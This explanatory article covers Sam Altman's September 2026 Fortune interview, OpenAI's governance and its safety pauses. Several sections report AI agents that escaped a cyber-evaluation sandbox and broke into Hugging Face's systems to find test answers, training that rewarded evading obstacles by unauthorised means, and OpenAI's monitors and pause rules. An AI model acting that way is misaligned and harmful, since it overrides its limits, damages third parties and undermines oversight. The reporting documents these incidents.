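# Sam Altman's September 2026 Fortune interview on the strain of leading OpenAI and on safety before commercial pressure

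## The interview, the week it was given and how it was published

On Friday 11 September 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave an hour-long interview to Alyson Shontell, editor-in-chief of the American business magazine *Fortune*. They spoke at OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay neighbourhood of San Francisco for an episode of Shontell's podcast, *Fortune 500: Titans and Disruptors of Industry*. The interview has become known for two statements in the headline and summary of the published transcript, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The first is a quotation from Altman about living with the job, "You get used to anything". The second, that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves, is the magazine's account of his position.

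Altman was 41 at the time. He went through Y Combinator, an accelerator that invests in very young companies, as a founder and was its president from 2014 to 2019, according to *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026). He cofounded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory for academic research. By autumn 2026 it was a for-profit company, and Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, put its worth at $730 billion.

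OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Each company defines its own purpose when it incorporates, so purposes can vary widely. Fortune (2025) gave a bank and an online education platform as examples. OpenAI also kept its original nonprofit. Altman told reporters in May 2025 that the nonprofit would choose the new corporation's board members, who would probably be the nonprofit's own board members at first.

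Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The sale could value OpenAI at $1 trillion, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). Commercial pressure is the influence that investors, the planned IPO, revenue and rivals have on the company's decisions.

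Early in the interview, Shontell brought up OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Her working definition of AGI was AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. (The transcript has "economically viable", presumably a slip for "valuable", the word in OpenAI's charter.) Altman agreed, but saw little point in arguing over exactly what counts as AGI. He said that "extremely capable models" were what mattered.

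A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and deployment is making the model available to users. A company that wants to slow down can pause a training run, which delays the model itself, or it can hold back deployment. A finished model that is held back can still cause trouble, as OpenAI found that summer when agents running on an unreleased model broke out of a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Alignment means getting a model to act as the people responsible for it intend. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

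### The week of 7 September

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model, on 3 September, eight days before the interview. Greg Brockman, Altman's cofounder, greeted it with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also called it AGI. By the following Tuesday there was news that an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth for ever or can break down. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize. Altman had not expected the advance so soon, according to Fortune's introduction to the transcript.

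On that same Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of its main rivals, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote on X that he was leaving the industry over safety. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, quotes his criticism of both companies: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly everything. The self-improving kind would upgrade itself, and the fear is that it would gain abilities faster than anyone could check them. Estrada also quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

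Coxon's claim was about what other people believe, and it was persuasive mostly because one of them agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right about what many researchers at the two companies believed. He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Figures like this are personal judgements, not measurements, and they were not new. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, pointed out that Elon Musk had long put the probability of doom at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25%. But that week such estimates reached a larger audience. Shontell compared the moment to February 2020, when the public began to take Covid seriously.

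On the day of Coxon's post, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco that revenue from business customers had grown 32% between June and July. Annualised revenue for the whole company rose 20%. On Thursday OpenAI unveiled a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms, built on Astra. Estrada reports both Friar's remarks and the launch. In the same few days Altman told staff that the company was considering slowing down its most advanced work, possibly together with other laboratories. Oreskovic takes this from a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources.

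Shontell opened by thanking Altman for his time after "a wild week of news". "They're all wild now," he answered. He said he had had almost a decade to prepare, and that he was "mostly grateful" to see so many more people grappling with the questions.

Shontell explained in her October profile that the interview had been arranged weeks earlier, when the first reports of rogue AI agents were coming out. Her first article can give the impression that she rushed to San Francisco after Coxon's post, because she wrote that she flew there to find the person best placed to say whether AI can be built safely.

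Altman gave the interview on Friday 11 September, the day before Amodei published his essay on slowing AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so he was not replying to it. But Fortune's stories all came out on the Saturday or later, and several of them discussed the essay alongside Altman's remarks. Garfinkle mentions Amodei's weekend statement and Altman's comments on the IPO in the same sentence, so a reader could easily think one man was replying to the other. Altman may have known that something was coming, since he spoke of "private discussions".

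### How Fortune published it

Fortune released the interview in pieces over a little more than three weeks. Most of the news came out on Saturday 12 September. Oreskovic's story about a possible pact among AI companies appeared at 11 a.m. Eastern Time, with the video embedded. Shontell's own short article, which does little more than introduce the video, followed at 12.38 p.m., and Ma's story on the IPO came out at 2.04 p.m. *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026), published at 3.54 p.m., covered Altman's suggestion that the American and Chinese presidents could earn the prize together with an agreement on AI. Axios reported the IPO remarks that afternoon in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026), and The Next Web reported them on Sunday in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026).

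Shontell (2026) wrote up the conversation in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, published on Monday 14 September in Fortune's newsletter for chief executives. Estrada covered it the same morning in the newsletter for finance chiefs, and Sataua's piece on the lessons of Y Combinator came out at lunchtime. Garfinkle's newsletter went out early on Tuesday 15 September, and the transcript appeared a few hours later under the byline "Fortune Editors". The last piece in the series was Shontell's magazine profile, published on 5 October. It describes Altman's manner and long pauses, quotes him selectively, and links to reporting from late September, after the transcript came out.

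The video is the best source for Altman's exact words, followed by the transcript. Fortune states that the transcript "has been lightly edited for length and clarity", so he may have used phrases that it leaves out. In the newsletter and the profile, Shontell quotes him as saying that we are "clearly, today, at a point on the curve" of great potential and real risk, but the transcript omits "today". Oreskovic's story keeps the repetition in "I think I think that will happen", which Garfinkle's newsletter removes. These differences do not change the meaning.

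The articles differ slightly more in how they quote Altman on the IPO. Shontell has him calling it "ill-timed" in both her first article and her newsletter, while Ma, Estrada and Garfinkle all have "ill-advised". He very likely said "ill-advised", because Ma quotes it in a complete sentence ("right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public"), while Shontell quotes only the word "ill-timed" in a sentence of her own. The number of articles with "ill-advised" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Fortune writers were all quoting one recording and Stan was repeating what Altman had told Fortune. Some of the coverage also makes the year of the IPO sound firmer than Altman did. He said "I would say not 2026", without committing to another year. Garfinkle's headline has the IPO moving to 2027, while Estrada more carefully writes 2027 or later.

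The differences over the 10% figure matter more. In the stories of 12 September it is Hubinger's estimate and covers the next decade, until about 2036. In the newsletter two days later, Shontell attributes it to "an Anthropic researcher" and gives the deadline as 2030. By October she describes Altman as rejecting a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's number seems to have been combined with Coxon's date, which makes the estimate much more alarming because it puts the same risk into less than half the time. Oreskovic reports only that Altman found a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable, and gives no date. All of these are paraphrases of Altman, and they establish that he rejected a risk of that size but not over what period.

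Shontell, Oreskovic and Garfinkle interpreted one exchange differently. Shontell had asked Altman why he did not get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the cofounder of Google DeepMind, and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, adding that he would not "pre-announce private discussions". Shontell wrote that Altman was making a pact with his peers to slow down, and Oreskovic wrote that the companies might be close to announcing one. Garfinkle took Altman to mean that the leading figures would probably meet at some point to discuss safety. Altman's words clearly support Garfinkle's reading. They support the stronger readings only if "that" meant an agreed plan as well as a meeting, and Altman does not use the word "pact" in any of the quoted remarks.

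The line about safety and business pressure is Fortune's summary, not a quotation. The closest quotation is in Sataua's story, where Altman describes telling investors that OpenAI must act against their financial interest for the good of humanity. He calls this "not a hard decision if these two things come in tension". Altman is promising what he would do in a conflict, but Fortune summarizes this as a standing rule about what sets the company's speed, which is a broader claim and harder to keep. The transcript's headline also mixes quotation and summary, with "You get used to anything" in quotation marks and "the burden of leading OpenAI" outside them.

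## What Altman has said about the strain of the job, from 2023 to the interview

By the time Fortune put "You get used to anything" in a headline, Altman had been talking publicly for more than three years about the strain of running OpenAI. In some interviews he worried about what ChatGPT might do to people, and in others he talked about his enemies, his workload or his own mistakes.

### The launch of ChatGPT and the dismissal

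In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Altman said at an *Economic Times* event in India that he lost the most sleep over "the hypothetical idea that we already have done something really bad" by releasing it. He feared that the release had started something OpenAI did not understand and could no longer undo, though he had no particular harm in mind.

Three months later, Altman sounded more bewildered than afraid when he said of his rise, "I can't imagine that this would have happened to me" (Pringle, 2023, *Even OpenAI's Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he's become*).

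On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. In December, according to Fortune (2023), he apologised to an audience for being "a little worn down" after "a long few weeks". He said it was weird to read things about himself that "just don't seem like me at all". His explanation, offered "in the spirit of having empathy for your enemies even", was that people were anxious about AI, as he was, and needed a person to project that anxiety onto. He said he would "unfortunately, for a little while, be that person, and that's all right".

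The burden had become other people's fear, much of it directed at Altman. "A little while" was optimistic, since *Vanity Fair* was still introducing him as the most recognised face of AI in autumn 2026.

He gave a longer account of the dismissal to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024, calling it "the most painful professional experience of my life". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he recalled a weekend when he had no idea what was happening but felt "a great deal of love and very little hate", with one big exception. He also said that at times he thought the crisis would be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety.

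But he was also glad it had come early. He had always expected "something crazy and explosive" to happen before anyone built AGI, and he thought going through it had "helped us build up some resilience". This was the first version of an idea he returned to in 2026, that people get better at bearing crises by having them. In December he had mostly sounded tired, but when he said this, four months after the event, his job was secure.

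### Small decisions and hundreds of millions of users

In February 2024 Altman told the World Governments Summit in Dubai by video that he was less interested in killer robots than in "very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI systems already in ordinary use do great harm without anyone intending it. He was describing a danger to the world, not complaining about his job, but he connected the two the following year.

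In July 2025 Altman was still speaking in general terms, telling the comedian Theo Von on Von's podcast that "no one knows what happens next." Von asked how people would survive if AI took their jobs, and whether they would lose their sense of purpose. Altman thought they would find new ways to contribute but warned that the change would be deeply unsettling for those who lost their livelihoods in the near term, Fortune (2025) reported.

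By September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT launched, Altman had a much more specific worry. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he lost sleep over the very small decisions OpenAI makes about how a model behaves, because each of them probably touches hundreds of millions of people. The headline of Roytburg (2025), *'I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched'*, comes from that interview. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman admits having sleepless nights since ChatGPT launch* adds his point that even minor changes to ChatGPT's responses can affect what people think and do in unpredictable ways.

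Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and its developer makes it slightly quicker to agree with them. If the change harms only one user in 100,000, it harms 5,000 people. Someone testing the new version on a few thousand conversations probably wouldn't notice.

Altman told Carlson that about 15,000 people die by suicide around the world each week and about a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of those people had talked to it. He thought OpenAI had probably failed to save lives it might have saved. The calculation explains how even a dull question about a model's wording could keep him awake, though it assumes that people who die by suicide use ChatGPT as often as everyone else, which nobody had shown.

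It is unclear how literally to take Altman's claim about losing sleep. Roytburg writes that Carlson wanted the "angst-filled" Altman, one who would admit to being tormented by his power, and that Altman spent about half an hour couching his fears. The reason Altman gave for losing sleep is better evidence than the claim itself, because it is specific and fits what he had told a very different audience in Dubai a year and a half earlier.

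It also differs from what he said in India in 2023, when he feared a single decision that OpenAI could not reverse. OpenAI can reverse most small decisions about a model's behaviour, but it always has another one to make, and by the time of the interview these decisions affected far more people.

### Family, routine and a year of mistakes

In a 2018 blog post on productivity, Altman called sleep perhaps the most important physical factor in how much he got done, and wrote that he let nobody schedule anything in the first hours of his morning. Eight years later he said his daily routine had "fallen to crap", as *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has 'fallen to crap'* (Munis, 2026) reported in February. He was unwinding at weekends on a ranch with no mobile phone service. At the time, OpenAI was preparing for a possible IPO and fighting Elon Musk's company xAI over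 allegations of stolen trade secrets.

He had also become a father in February 2025. He told Bloomberg that many people had said having a child would lead him to make better decisions for humanity. He replied, "I really wanted to get it right before, and do the best I could," and said he still did. His answer doesn't support the idea that fatherhood had made him more cautious, since he claimed to have been trying just as hard already.

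In the same Fortune (2026) article, an updated version of Munis's, Altman discussed how history will see him. He said that the dead get "zero value" from being remembered, and that he would rather have improved other people's lives and "felt useful".

In July 2026 he described a more ordinary problem on the investing podcast *Invest Like the Best*. 龙玥, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman looks back on OpenAI's hardest year"), reports him as saying that the past year had been quite hard and that this was partly his fault. Early in 2025 OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power and feared that revenue would not keep up, so it expanded into consumer apps and media, which could at least use the chips. Revenue then rose much faster than anyone had expected, and Altman said the plan now sounded absurd. OpenAI had to make a series of difficult cuts to return to its main business of selling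 AI. This kind of strain is not specific to companies that might build superintelligence, and the chief executive of an airline that had ordered too many planes could face it too.

One of the projects OpenAI dropped was Sora, its video app. Altman said on another podcast, *Relentless*, that while working on Sora he downloaded TikTok to learn why people cannot stop watching short videos. He had assumed he could easily keep to ten minutes before bed, but one evening he scrolled for an hour, and one Saturday afternoon for three. He deleted the app and turned off his phone's notifications. *奥特曼也逃不过刷TikTok上瘾* ("Even Altman can't escape TikTok addiction"; 闻乐 and 文婷, 2026), published on 1 August, contains an edited Chinese transcript of the podcast.

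At the end of September, a few weeks after the Fortune interview, Altman also told *The Every Podcast* that he used to lose his early mornings, his time of "maximum creativity", to problems that needed fixing. An AI agent now sorted these problems and showed him only the urgent ones. The interview archive CEOInterviews.AI summarises the conversation in its profile *Sam Altman*. The agent was a Dot, a product OpenAI was launching that week, so the story also advertised it. Even so, the complaint matches the routine he had described in 2018 and the collapse he had admitted to in February.

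### The September interview

According to the summary beneath the headline of Fortune's transcript, Altman "opens up about the personal strain of leading OpenAI". The headline and summary show that he said the words and that Fortune's editors took them to be about the burden of the job, but neither includes the question he was answering. From these alone, it is unclear whether "anything" meant the long hours, the hostility, the responsibility for dangerous systems or something else.

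Altman's answers at the start of the interview give a better idea of his mood. When Shontell asked how he felt about the future of AI, he brought up "almost a decade" of preparation (OpenAI was nearly eleven years old) and said that "we've had time to collectively wrap our heads around it". He did not mention stress. He was grateful for the public's new interest and thought the world was "overdue" for the conversation.

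In December 2023, the public's anxiety about AI was a strain on Altman. By September 2026, in a week when the public was far more frightened, he welcomed it as a sign that others shared his worry. He had some reason to, since a worried public would make it easier for OpenAI to slow down, or to ask its rivals and the government to help it do so.

Altman was also sure that the work was worth the trouble. "I know this will be the most important work I ever touch," he told Shontell, whose profile quotes him in a passage about curing all diseases and transforming energy and materials science. That belief can make almost any strain bearable, but it can also make it harder to stop, although Altman said he was willing to.

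Altman described pressure from other people in the most detail. He said OpenAI was under "all kinds of crazy pressure" from people who badly wanted different things. It had to "negotiate tense things with governments and with our ecosystem", meaning the companies and people around it. Sataua lists investors and competitors among those pressing OpenAI over how fast the technology should advance, and Altman said he would defy the investors if safety required it.

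Altman said he had learned how to handle this at Y Combinator. The accelerator owned small stakes in many start-ups, and its president could not give their founders orders. "At best you can govern—you don't get to, like, rule," he said. If a company behaved badly, he could tell its founders they were making a big mistake and hurting the community, and he could propose new norms, but then he had to hope they would listen. He called learning "how to govern versus run as an executive" a very important lesson. At OpenAI he took it to mean being "reliable partners to the world", so that others can understand what the company will do and know that it has weighed their interests.

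The comparison fits part of his job. Altman cannot command Anthropic, the White House or the Chinese government, so if he wants them to agree to common safety rules he has to persuade them, much as he once persuaded founders. It fits less well inside OpenAI. At Y Combinator he was a minority shareholder advising the people in charge, whereas he now runs the company and takes advice from shareholders and governments. He can pause one of OpenAI's training runs without negotiating new norms with anyone. His dismissal showed that his power there had limits, but the staff's revolt and his return within the week showed that he was hard to overrule.

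"We won't get every decision right," he added, while promising decisions that would benefit the whole ecosystem and not only OpenAI. Three weeks later he told *Vanity Fair*, "I'm going to make many individual decisions you clearly won't like." He conceded less the second time, since people may dislike a correct decision. In September he had admitted that some of OpenAI's decisions would be wrong.

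### Coping with stress, or losing a sense of danger

When Altman said "You get used to anything", he may have meant that he has learned to function under stress, which would be good for a company in OpenAI's position. Or the remark may show, intentionally or not, that he has lived with the danger for so long that it no longer alarms him as it should, which would be very bad for such a company.

His earlier words mostly support the first. The closest parallel is in the *Relentless* interview, given weeks before. The host asked how to adapt to an industry in permanent chaos, and Altman answered that nothing helps except practice. In the transcript by 闻乐 and 文婷, he says that someone can fully understand that there is always a solution and still lose their composure, and that they have to go through it over and over before they can stay calm. He says books cannot teach this. Young founders, in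 his view, get too emotional and make avoidable mistakes because they have been through so little, but anyone who works under high pressure for long enough learns to live with chaos. 闻乐 and 文婷 had an AI tool polish the text, so the wording is not reliably his, but it is plain enough that he is talking about keeping a clear head. What he told Fridman about resilience in 2024 points the same way.

One strong piece of evidence supports the second reading. In August 2025 Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him about the scale and speed of change in AI, and he compared it to "watching your own kid grow day to day". A parent sees every small change, he explained, "so it's, like, not as striking", according to Fortune (2025). He was saying that being close to the technology makes its progress look less dramatic than it is, rather than talking about his nerves. His reply to Shontell's remark about a wild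 week, "They're all wild now", is a joke along similar lines.

This kind of habituation has contributed to disasters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Space shuttle engineers saw damage to the seals of the booster rockets on one flight after another. The shuttle kept coming home, and they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, until a seal failed in 1986 and seven astronauts died. Nobody had to be reckless for this to happen, because each decision looked reasonable next to the one before it.

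Altman acknowledged the general problem in the same answer to Chang, saying that it did feel as if things were going very fast. That December he told Jimmy Fallon on *The Tonight Show* that he was worried about the "rate of change that's happening in the world right now". Fore (2025) put the remark in the headline of *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*. He did not sound numb when he talked to Shontell about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. "It was like, 'Okay, we're in a different league now,'" he said. According to later reports, OpenAI's models had also been on a dozen other websites. Altman would not call the incidents a total loss of control, but he said, "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen."

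But the break-in at Hugging Face supports both readings. Altman said that it surprised him, and Fortune reports that he called it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He would not have reacted like that if he had stopped noticing danger. But his need for a wake-up call also means that he had not fully recognized the danger before. Although he had been preparing for almost a decade, it took an actual break-in at another company to convince him that the models were in a different league.

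On balance, the coping reading fits Altman's words better, because he has said nearly the same thing at length about composure and has never said that he feels the risk less. But he describes a single process, repeated exposure, which could easily make him both cope better and feel the risk less. The remark is also not as sharp a break with his past as the headline might suggest. In 2023 he had already said "that's all right" about being a lightning rod. Getting used to the job is also consistent with what he told Carlson, since people can get used to sleeping badly.

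His interviews cannot settle the matter, partly because each host drew out a different side of him. Carlson wanted anguish, the host of *Relentless* wanted advice for founders, and Shontell interviewed him during a public panic. A better test is how serious a warning has to be before OpenAI slows down, and whether that threshold has risen over the years.

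## How OpenAI set its speed before the interview, 2018 to early September 2026

### The Charter and the cap on profits

In April 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory with no products to sell, it published a short statement of principles called the Charter. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the late stages of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

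OpenAI's promise to help a competitor win is unusual but narrow. OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help and would estimate the rival's chances. The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it doesn't limit how fast OpenAI may go when it is ahead. When Brockman wrote "Welcome to the AGI era" in September 2026, he was talking about OpenAI's own model.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating for safety would not be enough on its own. The Charter therefore included principles in favour of both slowing down and keeping up, but no rule for choosing between them.

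OpenAI mentioned the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 blog post. It added that safety needed to improve relative to capability, and described another restraint, a cap on shareholders' earnings. OpenAI hoped the cap would remove the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

The cap on investors' returns ended in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares with no such limit. That matters more than the change to the mission statement, which lost the word "safely" in the same restructuring, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

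The mission sentence in the 2018 Charter does not include the word "safely" either, whereas the cap limited how much money anyone could make from winning.

### Who could overrule Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company and owed its duty to the mission, not to shareholders. The board could formally stop anything the company did, and it could remove Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote.

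After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo sat on the board that took over after Altman returned. Four months later, Altman conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him, but that this had not worked in practice and was a failure of governance.

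There is little evidence for the common account that a safety-minded board lost to commercial interests. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. But that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the board could not have judged whether OpenAI was moving too fast, because it did not know what checks were in place. On either account, the directors were not trying to slow a training run, though a later board that wanted to slow one against Altman's wishes would have had good reason to expect the same revolt.

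The complaint about speed came from Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, another of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

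Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer reply the next day, he and Brockman wrote that they did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for future releases, and that it was fine if reaching it delayed those releases.

Leike had an interest in the matter, since he wanted more resources for his own team, and he joined Anthropic before the month was out. But press reports supported him. That May, unnamed sources told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to its 20%. In July the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for its model GPT-4o into about a week to keep a launch date. This is a fairly clear case of commercial pressure setting the pace.

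### Rules that make allowance for rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or to keep developing without stronger protection. OpenAI introduced it in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Altman is therefore responsible both for running the business and for deciding when to slow it down for safety.

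The 2025 version also says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change adds no meaningful risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

There is a sensible argument for this. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, restricting the next such model mostly inconveniences honest users. But staying more protective than a rival is a weak standard. If three companies block 95% of dangerous requests and a fourth releases a model that blocks 40%, each of the three could drop to 45% and still meet it. The requirement to add no meaningful risk is supposed to prevent that, but a company under pressure could easily persuade itself that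 the fourth company had already done the damage.

Altman made a simpler case for speed in July 2025, arguing that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. Around that time he spoke with Theo Von and, Fortune wrote, agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI. Altman's argument justifies hurrying only if a slower OpenAI would have little effect on its rivals' speed, and if OpenAI would be a safer winner than whoever replaced it, which each rival can also claim about itself.

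That December, Altman hurried openly in response to competition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes an internal memo in which he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising. Advertising would have brought in money, but he put it off to protect the main product.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise to step aside for a safer project, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The article calls the change a 180-degree shift, which is a bit strong, since omitting a promise from a new document does not revoke it. But a company that still meant to keep such an unusual promise would probably have repeated it. The new principles include the idea that society must contend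 with "each successive level of AI capability", which Altman repeated to Shontell almost word for word when he explained why the IPO could wait.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the activity. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later disabled the prototype, which had done most of the work.

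OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to OpenAI's notice (2026), and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research.

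The technical report came out on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), about two months before the break-in an internal team had noticed agents going onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by unauthorised means, which would teach them to do it again.

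So in June a warning from OpenAI's own monitoring did not stop even one test. I know of no evidence that the staff were thinking about revenue or rivals.

 They may simply have misjudged it, as people on call do. But nothing in the procedure forced them to stop when in doubt.

In Shontell's profile, Altman says the incident led to OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy. The company had been guarding against what customers might do with its models, but the incident involved a model that had no customers. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. It had monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every test in which a model could use tools.

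### What OpenAI paused

On 29 July Altman told reporters in Washington that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace" AI as models grow more capable. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and the signatories thought no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

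By then OpenAI had already paused some work unilaterally. It gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The pauses varied in length, but much of the coverage did not distinguish between them.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
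|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case by case, after the incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | As each piece of work met them |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

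The two-week pause was over by the time most people heard of it, and OpenAI described it in the past tense. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown began. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

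Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, was a separate reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity. A model earns that rating if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, although the model had not attacked anyone and the rating was still provisional. In June OpenAI had carried on after an actual alert, but six weeks later it paused work because of a test result, which is the best evidence in the record that its threshold for slowing down had fallen.

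The new monitoring also addressed the June mistake. Automated systems now had to monitor all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as Sol, and OpenAI aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

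The company also wrote of "great cost" and delays. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). At that rate, it would spend $15 million in less than three hours. The delay to its models presumably cost more, but nobody has estimated how much.

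OpenAI paused its most advanced training for safety reasons from late July until 28 August. The Deep View, a newsletter, called it the company's first deliberate pause. Altman said that it was not a response to one incident, and that OpenAI's most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected. OpenAI did not wait for its main rival, Anthropic, which said on 14 August that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI also did not invoke the clause about reckless rivals in its August announcements, although Anthropic and Meta had both admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

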